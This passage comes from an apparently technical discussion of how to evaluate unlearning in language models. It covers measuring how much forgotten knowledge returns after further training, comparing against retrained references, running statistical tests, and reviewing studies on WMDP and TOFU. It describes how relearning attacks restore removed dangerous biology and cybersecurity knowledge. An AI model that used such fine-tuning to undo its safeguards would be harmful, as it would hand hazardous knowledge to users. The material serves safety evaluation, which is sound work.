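Generalisation-induced recovery should appear when other text makes the forgotten answers more likely and the further training supplies something the reference lacked, such as a fact (Mary's school, for example) or a general rule. Another pass through the retain set will usually supply neither, unless the reference's training stopped early. The reference must also store the relevant facts in a form it can build on, and its score must be low enough to rise. Jeung and colleagues' stand-in, for instance, had already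 learned nearly all the facts that the retained documents shared, so related text could hardly have raised its score.

By these conditions, a clean model should gain little on exact book titles, the wording of a novel or random birth years. It may gain a good deal in cases where a researcher most needs a clean control, such as dangerous biology after training on background biology, or a public figure's life after training on news about that person's colleagues and home town.

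A smaller experiment could measure the effect directly. Suppose a researcher invents 200 people, each with a country of childhood, a native language and a birth year. Nine in ten speak the main language of their country, and the birth years are random. The forget set contains the languages and birth years of 100 people, and the retain set contains all three facts about the other 100. The researcher trains a reference model on the retain set, then continues training it on sentences that give only the countries of the 100 people in the forget set.

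If the questions have four choices and each birth year is equally likely to be any of them, the reference model could reach about 90% accuracy on native languages but should stay near 25% on birth years. If it has to write its answers instead, it may start below 25% on both, and a rise on birth years would show how much of the gain came from the format. Lu and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on TOFU in about 20 minutes, so an experiment of this size is practical.

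## Working out what a gap in recovery means

Suppose a researcher tests an unlearned model and its retrained reference with short-answer questions about the forget set. At first, the unlearned model gets 20% right and the reference 32%. After the researcher trains both on the same text, the unlearned model's score rises to 55% and the reference's to 44%. The unlearned model gained more, but the researcher can measure the difference in several ways, each suited to a different question.

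### Three quantities

As before, u₀ and uₜ are the unlearned model's scores before and after t steps of training, and r₀ and rₜ are the reference's.

| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rise | uₜ − u₀ | 55 − 20 = 35 points |
| Excess recovery | (uₜ − u₀) − (rₜ − r₀) | 35 − 12 = 23 points |
| Final gap | uₜ − rₜ | 55 − 44 = 11 points |

The final gap equals the starting gap plus the excess recovery. Here the unlearned model started 12 points below the reference, so the final gap is −12 + 23 = 11 points. Of the 23 points of excess recovery, 12 only undo over-forgetting, and the other 11 take the model above the reference, which never trained on the forget set.

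This split describes the totals, not individual facts. The unlearned model may have regained many facts from the forget set and still lack others that the reference model can infer.

The final gap matters most for a deletion request, because the person wants the model to contain no more information about her than one trained without her records. Excess recovery is useful to a researcher testing whether the unlearning method hid knowledge instead of removing it. It counts everything the training restored beyond the gain it produced in a clean model, including knowledge that a clean model would have had anyway. A developer who plans to release the weights can use the raw rise to see how far ordinary fine-tuning could undo a safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the final score of 55% may matter more than any of these three measures, since a user can exploit the answers wherever they came from.

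Either excess recovery or the final gap can be zero while the other is large. If the unlearned model had gone from 45% to 57%, its excess recovery would be zero, but its final gap would be 13 points because the unlearning was incomplete from the start. If it had gone from 20% to 44%, its excess recovery would be 12 points and its final gap zero.

*Distance Is Not Enough* gives enough data to calculate all three for real models. The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's fictional authors, and trained the unlearned models and the stand-in reference further on the retain set. Scores are extraction strength, from 0 to 1, averaged over three sizes of forget set. FRP, the paper's own method, zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

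| Model | Before | After | Raw rise | Excess recovery | Final gap | Model utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | −0.001 | – | – | 0.596, 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.221 | 0.199, 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.152 | 0.487, 0.603 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.307 | 0.308 | 0.349 | 0.561, 0.602 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.384, 0.464 |

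The reference's score barely moved, so the raw rise and the excess recovery are almost the same. Training on the retain set restored forgotten text to the unlearned language models but taught the reference none of it. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same full contrast in image classifiers.

RMU gives the clearest evidence of latent retention, because its score rose most while its utility changed little. The gradient-ascent model was badly damaged before the training and fully repaired after it. It ended at more than four times the reference's score, but repair alone should not have taken it past the reference. FRP has the smallest final gap, but its utility also stayed well below the reference's, so lasting damage may explain part of its resistance. The averages don't include the spread between seeds, which matters most for a difference as small as FRP's.

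### Whether 11 points is more than chance

Suppose the researcher trains five references from different seeds, and their final scores average 44% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The single unlearned model scores 55%. If unlearned models vary from seed to seed as much as references do, the test statistic is

t = 11 / (4 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 2.5.

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the one unlearned model, and the 1/5 for uncertainty in the average of the five references. With five references there are 4 degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 2.78 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. The p-value is about 0.07, so the gap falls short. It would have to be a little over 12 points to be significant. A one-sided test has a lower threshold, 2.13, but the researcher must choose it before seeing the scores.

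Adding references helps only up to a point, because the 1 under the square root stays the same. Using five unlearned models, each made from its own original model, helps much more. If their average is also 11 points above the references' average, with the same standard deviation, t is about 4.3 and the threshold falls to 2.31. In the image experiments of Lanyon and colleagues, unlearned models varied more than references did, so a test with one unlearned model probably overstates the significance of the gap.

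The noise in excess recovery has to be calculated separately. If the starting and final scores each have a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard deviation of the rise is 4 × √(2(1 − ρ)) points. The rise is less noisy than the final score when ρ is above 0.5, because models that start high tend to end high, and noisier when ρ is below 0.5.

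### What each pattern suggests

The table assumes that the differences are too large to be chance.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Rival reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models rise equally from similar scores | The new text taught both models the same things | Both reached the top of the test, or each gained different facts | Use harder questions and earlier checkpoints, and compare the models fact by fact |
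| Only the unlearned model rises, and it ends above the reference | Latent retention | The unlearned model learns this kind of material faster for some other reason | Test random facts that the new text cannot teach |
| Only the unlearned model rises, and it ends level with the reference | The training undid over-forgetting | Some forget-set facts returned while other knowledge stayed lost | Test the facts that every reference gets wrong |
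| The unlearned model ends below the reference | Lasting damage, or weights that are hard to train | The researcher chose a learning rate that suits only the reference | Try other learning rates, and teach both models new, unrelated facts |
| Both models stay flat | This text neither teaches nor restores the facts | The unlearned model still has the facts, but needs different training to show them | Train on more relevant text, or on part of the forget set |

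It is easy to mistake the fourth pattern for success. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, compared relearning in image generators with relearning in a retrained reference. They removed the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and male faces from a model of celebrity photographs (CelebA). They then trained each unlearned model and the reference on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and had a classifier count how many newly generated images belonged to the forgotten class. Their measure is

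|change in the unlearned model's share| / |change in the reference's share|.

A ratio of 1 means that both shares changed by the same amount. Mandal and Gottwald's own method, UNO, had a ratio of 0.27 on MNIST and 1.36 on CelebA. The other methods also had ratios below 0.32 on MNIST and above 1.3 on CelebA. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the CelebA models still encoded the male faces, while the MNIST result suggests successful unlearning.

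The MNIST conclusion does not follow, because a model with no trace of the digit 1 should relearn it about as readily as the reference, giving a ratio near 1. A ratio of 0.27 means the unlearned model was harder to teach than one that had never seen the digit. Damage can make a model harder to teach. The model treated with gradient ascent had a ratio of exactly zero and could no longer produce recognisable digits of any kind. UNO's images remained almost as good as the original model's, so its low ratio needs another explanation, such as weights from which the digit is unusually hard to reach by training.

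The CelebA result is better evidence of retention, but it comes from one run with 128 generated images per measurement. If the reference had gone from 0% to 30% male faces, a ratio of 1.36 would put the unlearned model at about 41%, and the standard error of that 11-point difference would be about 6 points. All four CelebA methods had ratios above 1, but they share the same reference run, so an unusually low reference result would have raised all four.

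A ratio also leaves out information that the three quantities contain. With absolute values, a fall would get the same score as a rise of the same size. In the worked example the ratio is 35/12, or about 2.9, which seems large for a model that ends 11 points above the reference.

### Ceilings and unequal starts

If the reference's score rises from 90% to 98% and the unlearned model's from 70% to 98%, the final gap is zero, but this may only be because scores near 100% leave little room for a difference. Harder questions or earlier checkpoints may reveal one.

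When two models start from different scores, which one gained more can depend on the scale. Suppose one model rises from 5% to 15% and another from 32% to 44%. The second gains more in percentage points, 12 against 10, but its odds of a correct answer rise by only about two-thirds, while the first model's odds more than triple. Researchers often measure such changes in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where the first model gains 1.21 and the second 0.51. If the first model is the unlearned one, its excess recovery is −2 points on one scale and +0.70 on the other. The gap between the final scores cannot change sign in this way, because 15% is below 44% on any scale that rises with accuracy.

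A researcher can avoid much of the problem by comparing models that have similar scores before retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compared two versions of an unlearning method this way on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. One version included MCU, which directs unlearning at patterns in the model's activations that vary little between examples. Because these patterns vary little, relearning is slow to reverse changes to them. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every pass of unlearning, retrained each one on part of the forget set, and compared checkpoints whose scores were nearly equal before retraining.

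| Comparison | Version | Before (%) | After (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | Without MCU | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| Main results | With MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Matched starts | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| Matched starts | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |

In the main results, MCU seemed to reduce the rise in score by 11.3 points, but the reduction was 6.6 points when the starting scores were matched. The difference between the scores after relearning changed much less, from 5.6 to 6.3 points. This supports Xiao and colleagues' view that the score after relearning is the better measure when starting scores differ.

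The same approach works with a reference. The researcher would choose the unlearned checkpoint whose forget-set score is closest to the reference's, then train both further. They should confirm the match on a second set of questions, because a checkpoint picked for its score on one set may have matched there by chance. Lee and colleagues went further in their distillation experiment by matching nearly all the reference's outputs before relearning, so initial differences cannot explain the head start they found.

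### Comparing the models fact by fact

Two averages can hide very different sets of answers. Suppose the test in the worked example has 100 questions, so the unlearned model finally gets 55 right and the reference 44. Both of these breakdowns are possible:

| Questions answered correctly by | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 40 | 24 |
| The unlearned model only | 15 | 31 |
| The reference only | 4 | 20 |
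| Neither | 41 | 25 |

In case A, the unlearned model correctly answers almost every question the reference does, and 15 more. In case B, the models disagree on half the test. Only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference in score, and a sign test on those gives a p-value of about 0.02 in case A and 0.16 in case B. This test compares only the two particular models, so it doesn't replace repeated runs with different seeds.

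With several references, the researcher can identify the facts that none of them answers correctly after the further training. If the unlearned model gets many of these right, inferences that a clean model could also make are unlikely to explain it. Some answers would be right by luck, however. To estimate how many, the researcher can set aside each reference in turn and count the facts it gets right that all the others miss. This compares each reference with one fewer model than the full set, so the researcher should compare the unlearned model with that smaller number too.

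This comparison can also reveal retained knowledge when the final gap is zero. For example, an unlearned model might regain ten facts it could only have learned from the forget set but still lack ten others that every reference model can infer, so the totals match.

### Repair around the forget set

If the score on general ability stays flat, repair is a less likely explanation but still a possible one, because unlearning can damage a model's ability in one subject and leave its other abilities nearly intact.

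Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested this by adding questions on harmless neighbouring subjects. (Peter Triantafillou is not the Triantafillou cited earlier.) The researchers unlearned dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the unlearned model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU.

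| Questions | Original model | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology (WMDP) | 69.8 | 26.9 | 68.7 |
| Harmless biology | 77.5 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Dangerous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.2 | 25.6 | 44.2 |
| Harmless computer security | 75.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 |
| Other subjects (MMLU) | 65.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

The harmless neighbouring knowledge had collapsed, and it came back completely. Fifty documents are unlikely to have retaught it all. It is more likely that unlearning had blocked the model's access to these subjects as a whole and that a little training removed the block. A researcher who checked only the score on other subjects, which rose by just 3.2 points, would probably rule out repair.

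The scores on harmless biology and computer security seem to come from about 40 and 20 questions, since they change in steps of 2.5 and 5 points. The damage, at least, also appears on a larger set of 100 computer-security questions. The model answered 32 of them correctly after unlearning, while models that unlearning had barely changed answered about 80.

Repair, latent retention, or both could explain the recovery here. If the further training only repaired the model, the model should end with about the same score as a clean model given the same training. Ataee and Triantafillou had no such clean model. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored at about chance on a strict test of dangerous biology, which suggests a clean model would end well below 68.7%. Most of the rise on that subject therefore probably came from retained knowledge that returned once the block was gone, although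 the 50 documents may have taught the model some of it.

A collapsed model can produce the opposite error. Gradient ascent left Llama near chance on other subjects, at 26.8%, and the further training barely improved that score. Its score on dangerous biology was 24.7% both before and after the training, which could be mistaken for perfect resistance. A collapse also doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. The same method reduced Zephyr-7B to near chance on every subject, but the same training restored 16.5 points on the forgotten material.

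For multiple-choice tests, the researcher should also ask the model to explain some of its newly correct answers. Training can change which of the four options a damaged model picks without restoring its knowledge of the facts.

### Separating one fact from general gains

Neighbouring questions show whether a whole subject has recovered. Testing whether a model kept one particular fact requires a comparison that holds almost everything else constant. Zhou (2026) designed such a comparison in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* to study how models forget when they keep learning new things. The study didn't test an unlearning method, but its design also applies to unlearning.

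Zhou invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium" and gave copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, different histories:

- The *learned* copy trained on the correct fact.
- The *control* copy trained on a different fact about Myrorak and on a statement that something else's element is zoridium. It knew both words but not the link between them.
- The *wrong* copy trained on a false answer to the same question, that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

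The facts rotated through these roles. Each one was learned in one copy and used as a control in another, so an unusually easy fact could not favour either group. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones, and finally relearned the correct answers.

Each answer had seven alternatives. If L is the log-odds that a model gives to the correct one, the saving for a single fact after u updates of relearning is

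[L(u) − L(0)] for the learned copy − [L(u) − L(0)] for the control copy.

This is one fact's excess recovery relative to the control copy. Zhou averaged it over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Across 192 facts, the average excess recovery was 0.177, and it was clearly above zero for each of three seeds. The effect is modest, since adding 0.177 to the log-odds would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. By a rougher estimate, earlier learning saved about 0.7 updates out of the nearly four needed to teach a completely new fact.

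The wrong copy relearned no faster than the control, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the saving. Zhou notes that the false answer may have interfered with relearning and cancelled any benefit from practice.

Starting scores were again unequal. The learned copy began relearning about 0.4 ahead in log-odds, more than twice the saving. When Zhou compared facts with similar starting levels, the saving was 0.22 to 0.26, so the head start had not produced it. There was also a ceiling effect. Measured in probability, the learned copy's lead peaked after about two updates and had almost vanished by 16, when both copies gave the answers probabilities close to 1, so a researcher who tested only at the end would have found no difference.

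To adapt the design to unlearning, a researcher would apply an unlearning method to both copies in place of the 3,000 new facts. The unlearning would damage both in much the same way, so a remaining difference in how fast they relearn would suggest that the difference came from the fact itself. Zhou's results come from one small model and invented facts, and unlearning may leave different traces than ordinary forgetting does.

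### When no reference is affordable

Without a retrained reference, a researcher can still measure the raw rise but cannot directly measure excess recovery or the final gap. The first step is to train the original model on the same text. If its score rises, the training improves test scores even when there is nothing to recover.

Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the researcher trains an unlearned model on most of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score on dangerous biology from 64.0% to 29.0%, and the later training raised it to 69.0%, five points above the original model's score. Recovery of old knowledge does not easily explain those five points. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option, so the training may have raised it by making the model more confident or more used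 to the format. The 69.0% is also the highest point of a smoothed curve, and the highest point tends to be an overestimate. Training the original model in the same way would show how much these effects add.

Deeb and Roger's test on held-out independent facts is the most direct substitute when the real forget set is a list of separate facts, because a clean model should only be able to guess the held-out ones. However, the facts may not be independent, since nobody can check every connection a large model might use. *BLUR* requires that the relearning text not contain the information needed to answer the test questions, but this rules out only direct teaching.

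Small test sets also add uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues had 144 biology questions and held out a fifth of them, or about 29. One more correct answer would raise ordinary accuracy by more than three points.

Researchers can instead invent random facts, teach the model half of them and hold back the rest. They then apply the unlearning method to the taught half, train the model further and test it on both halves. The untaught half gives the clean level directly, including any gain from learning the format. Even invented answers need screening, because the model may happen to rank some of them highly before it is taught them. Zhou rejected 12.6% of candidate facts because the base model already ranked the chosen answer first.

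This test is more informative about the unlearning method than about the real forget set. A rise in the score on invented facts is a strong warning about the method, but a flat score doesn't show that older knowledge is gone, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts from pretraining may be harder to remove.

**A clean base model.** If the forget set entered only during fine-tuning, the researcher can give the public base model the same further training as the unlearned model. A fact that returns in the unlearned model but not in the base model probably came from the fine-tuning data. But the base model also lacks the retain set, as in the TOFU test of Hu and colleagues, which could explain a lower score on facts that can be inferred from that set. The base model may also gain more than the unlearned model from learning the format, which would narrow the gap and hide some of the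 knowledge the unlearned model kept.

If the forget set is in the pretraining data, the base model isn't a clean comparison because it has already been trained on those documents. An older model released before the documents existed, or a filtered model like those of O'Brien and colleagues, can show whether the recovery training is likely to teach the facts at all. But a difference in size, data or training method could change how much that model infers, so subtracting its rise in score from the unlearned model's would give a number with no clear meaning.
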